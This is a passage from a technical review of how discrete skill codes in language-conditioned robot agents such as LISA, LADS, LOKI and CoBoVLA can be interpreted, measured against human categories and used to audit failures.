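The routine that they publish measures something slightly different. Its input is a set of vectors that already combine the instruction with the observations, so its output is the information that codes share with both together. If $z$ is the code, $l$ the instruction and $s$ the observations, this quantity has two parts:

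$$I(z;\,l,s)=I(z;s)+I(z;l\mid s)$$

The term $I(z;s)$ measures how much information the scene alone gives about the code. The term $I(z;l\mid s)$ measures how much the instruction adds once the scene is known, which is what matters for instruction-following. Suppose an agent has six tasks and uses a different code for each, equally often and regardless of the scene. Both the total and the instruction's part are then $\log_2 6$, or about 2.6 bits. Suppose a second agent instead ignores the instruction and chooses among six codes according to where the drawer and the mugs are. The total may again be 2.6 bits, but the instruction's part is zero, and the published routine can't distinguish this agent from the first.

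A usable measure would not be hard to define. In LISA, the instruction and the observations together fix the code, so no uncertainty remains once both are known, and

$$I(z;l\mid s)=H(z\mid s)$$

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the code when someone knows the scene but not the instruction. A researcher could estimate it by placing the agent in one scene, giving it many instructions and measuring how much the code varies.

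The routine has another peculiarity. When the agent runs, it always takes the nearest codebook entry. The routine instead gives every entry a probability that falls with its distance from the predictor's output $x$:

$$p(z^k\mid x)=\frac{\exp\!\big(-\lVert x-z^k\rVert^2/2\big)}{\sum_j \exp\!\big(-\lVert x-z^j\rVert^2/2\big)}$$

The result depends on how far apart the entries are, even if the agent's choices stay the same. If a codebook has two entries one unit apart, and half of the predictor's outputs fall exactly on each, the agent's choice carries one bit. But the routine gives each output a probability of 0.62 for its own entry and 0.38 for the other, so it returns 0.04 bits. If training moves the entries four units apart and the outputs move with them, the routine returns 0.996 bits, although the agent makes the same choices. The commitment loss can also raise the number, because it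 pulls the outputs towards their entries and so makes the probabilities less even. Some of the rise in the curves may therefore come from the geometry of the codebook.

The evidence linking mutual information to performance is also weak. Garg and colleagues trained one model for each setting. The agent succeeded 32 percent of the time with a horizon of one step, and between 43 and 52 percent of the time in all the other settings. If each figure comes from their usual 100 test instructions, chance alone could produce the nine-point gap among those other settings, and the link then depends mostly on the one-step setting.

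Ju and colleagues plotted similar curves for LOReL and CALVIN, and the increase was larger when they used their language decoder and reset unused codes. Their stated goal includes $I(l;z\mid s)$, which LISA's routine doesn't isolate. They illustrate why it matters with the instruction to open the drawer and pick up the cup, where the right skill depends on whether the drawer is already open. To optimise it, they replace $H(z\mid s)$ with $H(z)$, assuming that skills have little to do with the state. That assumption conflicts with the drawer example, and an agent that chose its codes from the scene alone could also have a high $H(z)$.

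### One scene, different instructions

Garg and colleagues kept the scene roughly constant and changed the instruction, to rule out that the agent was picking its code based on which actions the scene allowed. For example, it might choose the code for opening a drawer because the drawer is closed or because the arm starts near it. They started every episode with the drawer wide open, so that closing it was always possible, and gave the agent 16 commands.

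Four of the commands were different ways of telling the agent to close the drawer. For "close drawer", "close container" and "push drawer", it produced code 14 in all 20 runs of each. It failed at "push container", and Garg and colleagues don't report which codes it chose there. Code 14 never appeared in the 20 runs of each of the other 12 commands. Eight of these named a different action for the drawer, such as "open drawer", "pull container" and "rotate drawer", and four named a different object: "close mug", "close faucet", "push mug" and "push faucet".

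The best evidence that LISA's codes follow the instruction is that code 14 came up in all 60 runs with a wording that the agent understood, and in none of 240 runs with another command, in scenes where the drawer was equally open. "Close drawer" shares its object with "open drawer" and its verb with "close mug", so the predictor can't be relying on a single word. However, the 20 runs with each command are not independent tests, because the same network received the same words in similar scenes each time.

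The experiment covers one code out of 20 and one state of the drawer. Testing one instruction in many scenes would show whether "close drawer" still produces code 14 when the drawer is almost shut or when the arm starts on the far side of the table. The agent also failed at "push container", although it handled "push" in place of "close" and "container" in place of "drawer" separately. LISA's success rates on reworded LOReL instructions follow the same pattern, falling from 40 percent with the original wording to 33 percent with a new noun, 30 percent with a new verb and 20 percent with both. Those rates combine errors in choosing the code with errors in moving the arm, so they can't show how much of the drop comes from the codes.

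LADS allows a finer version of this comparison because its predictor gives a probability to every code. Jiang and colleagues started a LOReL episode and, before the arm moved, recorded the probabilities for the instruction "open drawer and move black mug right". They then entered "open drawer" and "move black mug right" separately with the current observation. The codes that were likely for the two-part instruction were also likely for one of its parts, and the same was true of "close drawer and turn faucet right". The predictor seems to treat a two-part instruction roughly as a choice between its parts. An inspector could see this from the probabilities before the arm moves, but a record of only the chosen code would not show that a second option was nearly as likely.

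### Holding one code fixed

To test whether the code determines what the arm does, Garg and colleagues switched off LISA's skill predictor and gave code 14 to the low-level policy for a whole episode. The arm closed the drawer. They report a high degree of success from different starting positions and with different random seeds, but give no success rate. They also show pictures of the arm turning the faucet left under code 4 and moving the white mug right under code 15.

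An experiment of this kind needs a comparison. The effect of code 14 on the drawer is the difference

$$\Delta=P\big(\text{closed}\mid do(z=14)\big)-P\big(\text{closed}\mid do(z=z')\big)$$

where $do(z=14)$ means that someone sets the code to 14, and $z'$ is some other code in the same starting scenes. If the drawer closed just as often under code 7, then code 14 would have no particular connection with it.

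In Liang and colleagues' table of baselines for LOReL, a policy that moves at random completes "close drawer" 52 percent of the time. An open drawer sticks out, and a moving arm will often bump it shut. One picture of a closing drawer is therefore almost no evidence of what code 14 does. The random policy succeeds 24 percent of the time on "turn faucet left" and 5 percent on "move white mug down", so a fixed-code run that moved the mug down on request would be much stronger evidence.

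Indirect evidence suggests that code 14 does better than chance. In LISA's table of results by task, the agent completed "close drawer" in all ten runs. A random policy would succeed in all ten only about once in 700 sets of ten runs. In the experiment with the open drawer, the agent produced code 14 every time for this instruction. If the same model produced both results and chose code 14 both times it selected a code in an episode, the ten ordinary runs are equivalent to ten runs with code 14 held fixed.

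Code 4 is harder to explain. In the same table, LISA never succeeds at "turn faucet left". This contradicts the pictures of code 4 only if the table and the pictures come from the same model, and Garg and colleagues don't state which model the pictures come from. The six rates in the table average 40 percent, which matches the LISA model that uses images and not the one that uses numerical states. Code numbers are arbitrary, so two separately trained models with 20 codes each would use the same number for closing the drawer only about one time in 20. Yet code 14 closes the drawer in the fixed-code run, in the open-drawer experiment and in the attempt to plan by hand. All three therefore probably used the same model, and it is likely to be the one that uses images, since the other experiments on two-part tasks used images. The pictures of code 4 may well come from that model too.

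Even so, ten failures don't prove that the arm can never turn the faucet left. An agent with a 25 percent success rate would fail ten times in a row about one time in 18. The pictures may show a rare success, or the code may work but the predictor fails to choose it. Counting successes over a few dozen runs with code 4 held fixed would separate these explanations. If the arm turned the faucet left in most of those runs, the problem would be the predictor's choice of code.

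Jiang and colleagues provide more of a comparison for LADS, because they set several codes by hand and plotted the paths together. They ran ten episodes for each code, always from the same starting position, and drew the gripper's path over the first ten steps. The codes for "open drawer" produced different paths, as described earlier, and so did the two codes for "turn faucet left", 0 and 9. Since the starting position was the same, these differences must come largely from the codes. This is good evidence that LADS's low-level policy responds to the code it receives.

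The paths show movements, though, not completed tasks. Jiang and colleagues give no success rates for these runs, and an episode in LOReL lasts 20 steps, so a ten-step run may end before the gripper touches anything. Their guess that code 3 pulls the drawer open is also untested, because they started it with the gripper nowhere near the handle. Running code 2 until the gripper reaches the drawer and then switching to code 3 would test this. In general, holding a code fixed from the first step suits behaviours that come first in a task, but it can make a code for a later behaviour look meaningless.

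A comparison with a continuous version of LADS, which replaces the codebook with vectors that can take any value, adds to the evidence that the low-level policy follows its input. Jiang and colleagues gave both versions the instruction "open drawer and move black mug right" and plotted the gripper's path over the first ten steps of ten episodes. With codes, the gripper started along the path for one of the two tasks. With continuous vectors, it took a path between the two, which makes either task harder to complete. It did so because the vectors for the two-part instruction tended to lie between those for its parts, as 50 samples showed. The movement changed with the vector, and in the version with a codebook, a reader could tell from the code which task the arm would start with.

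Feature steering is a similar experiment for vision-language-action models without codes. It raises or lowers an internal quantity of the network, called a feature, while the network runs. The result is harder to interpret because the instruction still influences the movement along every other path through the network. If the movement doesn't change, the feature may be irrelevant, or the rest of the network may have compensated. In LISA and LADS, once the code is fixed, the instruction has no other influence on the movement.

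### Changing codes during an episode

When Garg and colleagues planned by hand, they switched from code 14 to code 2 midway. In the run that worked, the arm closed the drawer and then turned the faucet, which is some evidence that changing the code changes the behaviour. In the run that failed, the arm reopened the drawer. They give no success rate for planning by hand.

The researchers attribute the poorer results to the part of a skill that people can't read from words, but the experimental setup may also have contributed. They fixed the whole plan in advance, with 20 steps for each code, whereas the trained predictor chooses a code every ten steps using the latest observations. If the drawer came open at step 28, the predictor could return to code 14 at step 30, but the fixed plan could not. Letting a person watch the arm and choose a code every ten steps would show how much of the gap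 comes from the codes being hard to read.

The layout of the table may explain the failure more specifically. Ju and colleagues note that the faucet stands in front of the drawer in LOReL, so the arm can easily push the faucet's handle to the right while opening the drawer. They say this is why LCSD's code 0 covers both tasks. LISA's code 2 may be a similar case. Its word cloud is about turning the faucet right, but the movement it produces may also catch the drawer. If the drawer's position is ignored, such a movement would look like turning the faucet, and a person who reads only the word cloud would not know that it could affect the drawer.

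The link between LCSD's code 0 and both the drawer and the faucet could come from the counting method. If the map of codes to words includes episodes with instructions such as "open the drawer and turn the faucet to the right", a code that only turns the faucet would also collect the words for the drawer. If the map comes from single-task instructions, the agent must have used code 0 for both tasks. Running the agent with code 0 fixed and the drawer closed would show whether the code moves the drawer, the faucet or both, but Ju and colleagues don't report any runs with a fixed code.

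Garg and colleagues added "move white mug right" and "move black mug down" to their tests. In the six standard tasks, the black mug is moved only right and the white mug only down. They hoped that LISA would combine separate codes for colours and directions to form the new tasks, but they did not observe this. The skills they name are whole tasks, such as closing the drawer or moving the white mug right.

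LISA is unlikely to learn separate codes for colours and directions because its low-level policy receives only one code at a time. If the predictor selected a code for "white" and, ten steps later, a code for "right", the policy would no longer have the colour when it received the direction. It would have to infer the colour from the arm's position, which works only if the gripper has already reached the white mug. A person who wants the arm to move the black mug instead therefore can't just replace the colour in LISA's plan. They have to find a code for the whole task, if the agent has learned one.

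## How closely learned codes match human categories

Training doesn't require an agent's categories to match the ones people use. Three scores measure how closely they agree. Purity and normalized mutual information compare the codes with human labels, and boundary F1 compares where behaviours begin and end in each.

### Purity and normalized mutual information

Suppose a person watches 100 segments of robot movement and labels 50 "open drawer" and 50 "close drawer". Each segment covers the time one code was active, and the agent used three codes. The first was active in 50 segments, 25 from each task, in which the gripper approaches the handle. The second was active in 25 segments, all from opening, in which the arm pulls. The third was active in 25 segments, all from closing, in which the arm pushes.

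Purity is the share of segments whose label is the most common one for their code:

$$\text{purity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_k \max_y n_{k,y}$$

Here $n_{k,y}$ is the number of segments with code $k$ and label $y$, and $N$ is the total number of segments. Each of the three codes contributes 25 segments, so purity is 75 percent.

Normalized mutual information (NMI) divides the information that codes and labels share by the average of their two entropies:

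$$\text{NMI}=\frac{2\,I(z;y)}{H(z)+H(y)}$$

The labels have an entropy of 1 bit. The pull and push codes each determine the label, while the approach code, which covers half of the segments, leaves the full bit of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore 0.5 bits, which leaves 0.5 bits of shared information. The codes have an entropy of 1.5 bits, so the NMI, calculated as twice the shared information divided by the sum of the two entropies, is 1/2.5, or 0.4. Some researchers instead divide the shared information by the smaller or the larger entropy, which would give 0.5 or 0.33 for the same data, so an NMI is hard to interpret without its formula.

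A person could name these codes after watching a few segments. The codes score poorly because they correspond to phases of a task, while the labels describe whole tasks. If the labeler had written "approach", "pull" and "push" instead, the same codes would have scored 100 percent and 1.

Another weakness of purity is that it rises with the number of codes. If every segment has its own code, each code has only one label, so purity is 100 percent even though the codes group nothing together.

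| Codes for the 100 segments | Labels | Purity | NMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code for everything | open, close | 50% | 0 |
| Approach, pull, push | open, close | 75% | 0.40 |
| 20 codes assigned at random, five segments each | open, close | about 68% | about 0.06 |
| One code per segment | open, close | 100% | 0.26 |
| Approach, pull, push | approach, pull, push | 100% | 1 |

Twenty randomly assigned codes have a purity within seven points of that of three sensible codes. Reports of purity should therefore include the number of codes and, preferably, the purity of a random assignment.

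### Where one behaviour ends

Purity and NMI take the segments as given, but an agent may also divide a recording in places where no person would. Boundary F1 measures this. Kipf, Li and colleagues (2018), in *CompILE*, treat the agent's boundaries and the true ones as two sets of time steps. Precision is the share of the agent's boundaries that match a true one, recall is the share of true boundaries that the agent found, and

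$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

A match can mean the same time step or, with a tolerance, one nearby.

The tolerance strongly affects the F1 for agents with a fixed horizon. Suppose LISA has 40 steps to close the drawer and turn the faucet left, and the drawer takes 13. The agent can change its code only at steps 10, 20 and 30, so the best record is 14, 4, 4, 4, with the change at step 10, three steps early. The F1 is 0 with a tolerance of one step and 1 with a tolerance of three, although 37 of the 40 steps have the right code in either case.

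The three remaining steps can also affect what the code means. From step 10 to step 13, the arm is still closing the drawer while the faucet code is active. If many training segments contain the end of one behaviour and the start of another, a code may come to represent the mixture, even though a person would name it after the larger part.

A generous tolerance can also make a poor method look good. Marking a boundary every ten steps, whatever the arm is doing, puts a mark within one step of 30 percent of true boundaries, within three steps of 70 percent and within four steps of 90 percent. Measuring precision reveals the problem when behaviours last much longer than ten steps, because most of the marks are then far from any change of behaviour.

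CompILE, an agent developed by Kipf and colleagues, learns where to divide a demonstration into segments, gives each segment a code, and learns a policy that reproduces the segment's actions from the code. They tested it on a simulated arm with two joints that had to touch three coloured spheres in order. A program generated the demonstrations, so they knew exactly when the target changed. Over five training runs, CompILE's boundaries reached an average F1 of 74 percent for exact matches and 79 percent for matches within one step. A simpler method, which places boundaries where the demonstrator's action is hard to predict, reached 39 and 47 percent.

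Kipf and colleagues helped CompILE by specifying the number of segments. When they allowed five segments for demonstrations of three tasks, the exact F1 fell to 47 percent. The network often put the extra boundaries at the end of the recording, but sometimes split a single task. Task labels helped far more than the correct number of segments. In one variant, Kipf and colleagues supplied the correct task for each segment during training but not the boundary positions, and the network found the boundaries almost perfectly, raising the F1 to 99.7 percent.

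Training without labels needs some criterion besides accurate imitation for choosing how to divide demonstrations into skills. *Learning Options via Compression* (2022) shows this in a grid world where an agent picks up three objects in order. The paper counts the end of each pickup as a true boundary. Two earlier methods, VTA and DDO, which only try to make the demonstrations probable, put a boundary after almost every step. They therefore found nearly all of the true boundaries, but their precision was only 0.19 and their F1 0.32. The paper's method, LOVE, had a precision of 0.90, a recall of 0.94 and an F1 of 0.92. All three methods reproduced the demonstrations well, so their imitation scores did not reflect this difference.

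LOVE prefers divisions that compress the recordings. It minimises the average number of segments per recording, $n_s$, times the entropy of the codes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CL}=n_s\,H(z)$$

A test with coloured video frames shows the effect of this term. Each recording has six patterns, and each pattern is three frames of one colour. The colour is yellow with probability 0.4, blue with probability 0.4 or green with probability 0.2. The entropy of this distribution is 1.52 bits, so one code per pattern takes 6 × 1.52, or about 9.1 bits per recording, while one code per frame takes three times as many. LOVE came close to the 9.1-bit minimum and reached an F1 of 0.91, against 0.82 for VTA, although both fitted the frames about equally well.

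Compression alone doesn't settle how large the units should be. If each pair of patterns had its own code, there would be three segments instead of six, each with 3.04 bits of entropy, and the total would still be 9.1 bits. The larger codebook would take more space to describe, which would favour single patterns, but LOVE does not directly minimise that part of the description. A person would probably see three colours rather than nine pairs. If a demonstrator in a kitchen nearly always pulled the microwave door right after reaching for it, people could reasonably describe the sequence as one action or two.

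LAST, the method in *Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference* (2024), uses fewer bits to encode a step if the agent probably continues the same skill, whereas code length in LOVE does not depend on the previous step's skill. Training in LAST therefore discourages switching skills. This counters the tendency to cut after every step, but it favours fewer boundaries without favouring any particular place for them.

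People may still be able to interpret codes with a low F1. When *Learning Options via Compression* required each of DDO's skills to last at least three steps, the F1 rose only to 0.35 because the skills stopped at seemingly random places. But each skill appeared to move the agent towards an object, a behaviour that is easy to recognise and name.

### The right boundaries with other categories

An agent can also divide a recording at the same points as a person but group the segments differently. In CompILE's grid world, the task list identifies each pickup by the type of object, and the network found the boundaries of these pickups reliably. But Kipf and colleagues observed that its codes mostly represented locations and depended only slightly on the object. Someone who watched recordings in which a tree was usually in the top left corner might label the code for that corner "go to the tree"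 and discover the mistake only when the tree was elsewhere.

Nothing in the training favoured objects over locations, since either describes where the agent went. Locatello and colleagues proved a general form of this result in 2019. When independent factors generate the data, such as the colour of an object and the direction of a movement, then for every representation that keeps the factors separate, there are infinitely many others that mix them thoroughly and fit the data just as well. Learning without labels therefore can't identify the separate factors without some further assumption in the method or about the data.

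The theorem concerns continuous quantities, but four tasks and two binary symbols are enough to see the same problem in a discrete code:

| Task | Separate code | Mixed code |
|---|---|---|
| Move the white mug right | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Move the white mug down | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Move the black mug right | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Move the black mug down | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

In the separate code, the first symbol is the colour and the second is the direction. In the mixed code, the first symbol is also the colour, but a second symbol of 0 means "right" for the white mug and "down" for the black one. If the four tasks are equally common, then in both codes each symbol value comes up half the time, the two symbols are independent, and each pair identifies its task, so no count over the recordings gives a reason to prefer either code. With the mixed code, a person who had watched only the white mug would name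 the second symbol "direction" and be wrong about every movement of the black mug.

LISA and LADS learn from instructions as well as movements, so the theorem does not rule out that they learn separate factors. Words such as "white" and "right" recur across instructions, and a training method could use that repetition. Kipf and colleagues suggest that labels for a small part of the data, or pairs of demonstrations with the same task list, might also help separate the factors. The jump to 99.7 percent in their experiment with labelled tasks offers some support for this, although those labels covered all the training data.

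A network has even more freedom with latent action codes, which it infers from successive video frames when the recording doesn't include the motor commands. The codes have to account for changes in the picture, including those caused by a moving camera or a person walking past, so a code can stand for something the robot did not do. To rule this out, researchers have to compare the codes with recorded commands or human labels for at least part of the video.

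### Categories from a vision-language model

One way to add an assumption is to use a measure of similarity from a model already trained on human descriptions. *EXTRACT* (Zhang, Heo and colleagues, 2024) uses a vision-language model, trained to relate images to text, to turn each frame of a recording into a vector. It subtracts the first frame's vector from each later one, so that the result represents what has changed since the start, and sorts these differences into eight clusters. Each frame's cluster number is its skill code. A filter then removes most assignments that last only a few frames.

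The subtraction was necessary because when Zhang and colleagues clustered the vectors themselves, the skills were specific to one layout of the scene or one object. Picking up a cup on the left and picking up a cup on the right would then be two skills, much as in CompILE's grid world. The model's knowledge of language did not prevent this, so the researchers had to build in the assumption that a skill is a change in the scene rather than the scene itself.

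As evidence that the clusters are meaningful, Zhang and colleagues show two randomly chosen segments from each of the eight clusters in the simulated kitchen. In cluster 3 the arm handles the stove knobs, in cluster 5 it reaches for the microwave door, and in cluster 7 it reaches for a cabinet handle. Random segments are better evidence than hand-picked ones, but two per cluster is a small sample. If only 70 percent of a cluster fitted its name, two random segments would still both fit it about half of the time. They report no purity or other score against human labels, although one would have been fairly easy to compute because the kitchen's subtasks are known.

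The clusters look well separated in a two-dimensional plot, which means that the vision-language model places the groups far apart. A person might still divide the movements differently, and a clustering method set to find eight groups will return eight from any data.

The researchers chose eight because it gave the "most visually pleasing" clusters in the kitchen. Their judgement was a light form of human supervision, and it partly explains why the clusters look tidy in the pictures. Performance alone would not have determined the number, because the agent learned new kitchen tasks about equally well with three, five or eight clusters and did worse only with 15. Three clusters and eight can't both match the categories a person would use for the same kitchen, so an agent can evidently do well with categories that differ from a person's.

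A code in EXTRACT also specifies less of the robot's behavior than one in LISA. The policy receives the cluster number together with five continuous numbers that adjust how the arm carries out the skill. A reader who knows that a code means "reach for the microwave door" therefore can't tell from the code how the arm will reach for it.

### LOKI and the effect of forced alignment

*Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories* (Zhu, Vanniasinghe and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim for its method, LOKI, describing the skills it finds as "strongly aligned with human intuition". The data are 71 demonstrations in the simulated Franka Kitchen, about 24 for each of three tasks. Each task is a series of four subtasks, such as opening the microwave, moving the kettle, turning on the light and opening the hinged cabinet. The method receives the movements and a task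 label, but not where the subtasks begin and end.

LOKI works in two passes. The first trains a codebook in which the task label restricts the choice of entry. A movement that occurs in only one of the three tasks, such as moving the kettle, lies close to one entry, while a movement that all three tasks share, such as opening the microwave, lies about equally far from several. LOKI places boundaries where the distances shift from one pattern to the other. The second pass trains another network to reconstruct short windows of movement and proposes further boundaries where the reconstruction error jumps. It then clusters the resulting segments and removes any second-pass boundary between neighbouring segments in the same cluster.

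Whether a skill counts as task-specific depends on the three tasks in the data. Moving the kettle counts as task-specific only because just one of them includes it. If a fourth task had also included it, moving the kettle would have been a shared skill, even though people would still understand the action in the same way.

LOKI's last step bears most on the claim. For each task, it finds the most typical sequence of skills among the demonstrations and forces every demonstration into that sequence. If most demonstrations of a task have a boundary that one lacks, the method can add it to that one. All demonstrations of a task then have the same codes in the same order, whatever happened in them.

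If, before the alignment, the method had processed 24 recordings separately and found the same four skills in each, that would have been good evidence that the skills corresponded to something real in the demonstrations. After the alignment, the recordings agree because of the procedure, and they would agree just as perfectly if the typical sequence made no sense. Someone who knows the task also learns nothing from the order of the codes, because the task determines it completely. If one demonstrator had nudged the kettle, gone back to the microwave door and then returned to the kettle, the codes would not show it.

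The alignment fixes the order of the skills but not their exact timing, so boundary positions can still be evidence of how well the skills match human subtasks. Zhu and colleagues plot the boundaries of selected recordings over the true subtasks, and the two mostly coincide. They don't report a boundary F1 for all 71 recordings, which would show whether the selected ones are typical. The plots would also be more informative if they distinguished boundaries LOKI found in a recording from those it added because other recordings had them.

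Their other main plot projects the segments onto two dimensions and colours them by true subtask. They acknowledge that segments of the same subtask are widely scattered, but note that the cluster centres lie apart. The clusters for the microwave and the hinged cabinet are neighbours, which they attribute to the rotating movement both doors require. This is plausible, but they report no purity or NMI with the plot. Widely scattered points with distinct centres could mean that 95 percent of the segments are in the right cluster or that 60 percent are.

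Zhu and colleagues report only one number about boundaries, the accuracy of the termination function, a small network that predicts from the current state whether a skill is finished. Trained on the final states of the segments that LOKI had found, it was correct 93.7 percent of the time within four steps of a boundary. This mainly shows that the ends of LOKI's segments are recognisable from the state. Zhu and colleagues call the boundaries in this test ground truth but do not specify whether they come from the kitchen's subtasks or from LOKI's own segments. The test would be a comparison with human categories only if the boundaries came from the subtasks.

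The figure is also hard to judge without precision and recall. If it is calculated over individual states and skills last 50 steps, a function that never signalled the end of a skill would still be correct 82 percent of the time, because it would be wrong only in the nine states around each boundary.

### Motion codes in CoBoVLA

CoBoVLA's action codes come from compressing demonstrations, without labels or instructions. Arora and colleagues then describe each of the 32 main codes by averaging over the LIBERO-Goal segments that it covers. They record whether the gripper opens or closes, which way it travels, and how many of the ten tasks use the code. These are some of the entries:

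| Code | Gripper | Main movement | Segments | Tasks that use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | open | forward | 279 | 7 |
| 7 | open | down | 247 | 9 |
| 27 | closes | down | 117 | 9 |
| 0 | closed | up | 168 | 8 |
| 18 | closed | forward, sideways and up | 233 | 6 |
| 30 | opens | little | 80 | 8 |
| 10 | opens | little | 39 | 7 |
| 17 | closed | down | 119 | 2 |
| 20 | open | little | 261 | 10 |

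The gripper closes in 91 percent of the segments assigned code 27 and opens in all of those assigned code 30 or 10. A demonstration of picking something up typically begins with codes 25 and 7, so a reader can follow it as an approach, a descent, a grasp, a lift and a release. This evidence is more systematic than a few pictures because it covers every segment of every code.

The gripper closes 91 percent of the time when code 27 is in force, but the share of grasps that occur under code 27 must be much lower. Seven of the ten tasks require the arm to pick something up, so at least 278 of the 428 demonstrations contain a grasp. The gripper closes under code 27 in only about 106 segments, so the code can account for fewer than four in ten grasps. Many of the others probably fall on the edge between two segments, because the segmentation tends to cut close to the moment when the gripper changes.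 An inspector could trust code 27 as a sign of a grasp, but its absence doesn't show that the arm has grasped nothing.

Six of the 32 codes, including code 20, are harder to name because they involve little travel and no typical change of the gripper. Together they cover about a quarter of the segments. The description leaves out rotation, so some of these codes may stand for turning the wrist. Codes 4, 6, 7 and 19 share a name because they all lower the open gripper, though by different average distances. If a person labelled all of their segments "lower the gripper", purity would not suffer, but the NMI would fall because the agent splits that one category across four codes.

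These categories describe motions rather than tasks. Half of the codes appear in at least seven of the ten tasks, and code 20 appears in all ten. A reader who sees an approach, a descent and a grasp would need the step code to tell whether the arm is reaching for the bowl or the wine bottle. Code 17, which is used mainly for turning on the stove, is one of the few that indicate a particular task.

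Arora and colleagues compared their learned codes with a codebook of the same size whose segments they cut by a hand-written rule, wherever the gripper opens or closes. They tried to identify the task of each new demonstration by finding the known demonstration with the most similar sequence of codes. This worked for 73 percent of demonstrations with the rule and 62 percent with the learned segments. But 74 percent of the learned sequences of three consecutive codes also occurred in another task, compared with 35 percent with the rule, and the learned codes reproduced the movement with about half the error. The learned codes describe the movement better partly because they do not follow the events that a person would choose.

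The learned boundaries fall within three steps of 87 percent of gripper changes, but some of these matches would happen by chance. Each boundary covers seven time steps at that tolerance. If boundaries came every 13 steps, the median segment length, regardless of what the gripper did, they would match about 54 percent of the changes. The same estimate gives about 44 percent for the run that started from windows of 32 steps, which matched 72 percent, and about 18 percent for the run that started from windows of 64, which matched 26 percent. These estimates are rough because segments vary in length, but they suggest that the first two runs did detect the gripper changes and that the third hardly did.

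The 87 percent figure measures recall, and the corresponding precision is low. A typical demonstration has a sequence of nine learned codes, with eight boundaries between them, but only about two gripper changes. Low precision isn't necessarily a flaw, since people would also recognise the switch from approaching an object to descending on it as a boundary. But gripper changes can confirm only about a quarter of the boundaries, and Arora and colleagues have no human labels for the rest.

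### Retraining, and disagreement among people

The three starting windows also show that the same method can produce different categories from the same demonstrations. An inspector may have to relearn the codes whenever somebody retrains the agent, because the code numbers will change and the groupings may too.

NMI can also measure how closely the codes from two training runs match, because it ignores how the codes are numbered. Suppose one run produces the codes approach, pull and push for the 100 drawer segments, and another produces one code for opening and one for closing. Both sets are easy to read, but the NMI between them is 0.4, the same as in the example with human labels. An inspector's notes on the first run would be of little use for the second.

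The published scores give some idea of how much training runs differ. On the coloured frames, VTA's boundary precision averaged 0.87 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.19, while LOVE's averaged 0.99, with a standard deviation of 0.01. For the arm that touches spheres, CompILE's exact F1 varied by 3.3 percentage points with discrete codes and by 12.1 with continuous ones. These figures compare each run with the true boundaries rather than with other runs, so two runs with the same score could miss different boundaries.

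In the grid world, *Learning Options via Compression* trained each method from three random starting points and kept the run that did best on that method's own objective. This selection did not use the true boundaries, so it did not give LOVE an unfair advantage. But LOVE's score of 0.92 comes from the selected run, and training it only once might give a worse score.

Human labels also vary. Kipf and colleagues refer to psychological research in which people divide experience into large events made up of smaller ones. Two people can therefore label the same recording differently without either being wrong. Suppose a robot picks up three objects. One person marks the two moments when the robot turns to a new object. Another also marks the three moments when it stops moving and starts to grasp, for a total of five. If the second person's boundaries are treated as predictions of the first's,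 precision is 2/5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.57. An agent that matched either person perfectly would therefore get an F1 of 0.57 against the other.

Sometimes the true boundary is unclear. In one of CompILE's grid-world tasks, the agent only has to visit an object, and it may walk over that object by accident on the way to another. The program that generated the task assigns the visit a definite time, but a person watching might choose either the accidental crossing or the intended visit.

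For CompILE and LOVE, the reference boundaries came from the design of the artificial tasks, not from people who watched the recordings, so it is unknown whether an F1 of 74 percent is lower than the agreement between human labelers. Two people could label the same recordings independently, and the F1 between them would be a fairer standard than 100 percent. They could also mark both large and small events, so that the codes could be compared with each set of labels separately. CoBoVLA's action codes would probably match the small events well and the large ones poorly, which a single score would hide.

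## Tracing a robot's failures through its codes

A code can help explain a failure even if it matches no human category, as long as an auditor knows which code the instruction should have produced. Arora and colleagues audited CoBoVLA in this way. They ran the robot once on each of the 4,092 paraphrases in LIBERO-Para and compared its step codes with the outcomes. The robot succeeded in 3,320 episodes (81.1 percent) and failed in 772.

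### Expected and unexpected codes

Each of the ten original instructions has its own step code, which serves as the expected code for all of its paraphrases.

| Step codes | Episodes | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 3,459 | 3,148 (91.0%) | 311 |
| The code of another of the ten tasks | 181 | 0 | 181 |
| A code that belongs to none of the ten tasks | 417 | 137 (32.9%) | 280 |
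| The expected code, plus a second step that nobody asked for | 35 | 35 (100%) | 0 |

The last three rows cover 633 episodes, of which 27.2 percent succeeded. With the expected codes, the success rate was almost the same as with the original wording, 91.4 percent. The planner and the actor never receive the words, so odd wording can do harm only by changing the codes. In a VLA without this separation, odd wording could also disturb the robot's movement while it pursued the right task.

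None of the 181 episodes with another task's code succeeded, and in 175 of them the robot followed a plan for the wrongly chosen task. Arora and colleagues identified each plan by merging repeated action codes and finding the task whose demonstrations had the most similar sequence. Because this method identifies only the plan, the robot may also have failed to complete the wrong task in some of the 175 episodes.

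About a third of the episodes with an unfamiliar code still succeeded, probably partly because of how the planner was trained. Its training used the step codes of randomly chosen paraphrases and replaced each of the six entries with a random one 5 percent of the time, so about a quarter of the training samples had at least one replaced entry. The planner can therefore often find the right task from a partly wrong code, and an auditor should treat an unfamiliar code as a warning rather than proof of a misunderstanding.

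All 35 episodes in which the codes show a superfluous second step count as successes, probably because the simulator scores the requested task before the robot starts on the next one. The success rate therefore doesn't reflect the extra step, though a real robot might carry on and do something nobody wanted.

### "Sideboard" and "cabinet"

The expected code for "put the bowl on top of the cabinet" is 16 16 16 27 16 16. When a paraphrase replaced "cabinet" with "sideboard", the code became 13 13 13 27 13 13. The object slot stayed at 27, but the five goal slots changed from 16 to 13, which gives the code for "put the bowl on the plate". In the run that Arora and colleagues illustrate, the arm put the bowl on the plate. CoBoVLA made the same substitution for 32 of the 34 paraphrases of this instruction that used "sideboard". CoBoVLA computes the step code from the text before the arm moves,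 so an inspector with a list of the ten codes could have stopped the robot in time.

The same swap also produces errors with the wine bottle, which look unrelated to the bowl errors on video. When the object slot has 17, for the wine bottle, 16 in the other slots means the top of the cabinet and 13 means the rack. The instruction "Swiftly put the wine container on top of the sideboard" produced the code for the rack. Confusions between 13 and 16 account for 127 of the 181 episodes. In 48 of them, the code sent the bowl to the plate instead of the cabinet; in 41, it sent the bottle to the rack instead of the cabinet; and in 38, it sent the bottle to the cabinet instead of the rack.

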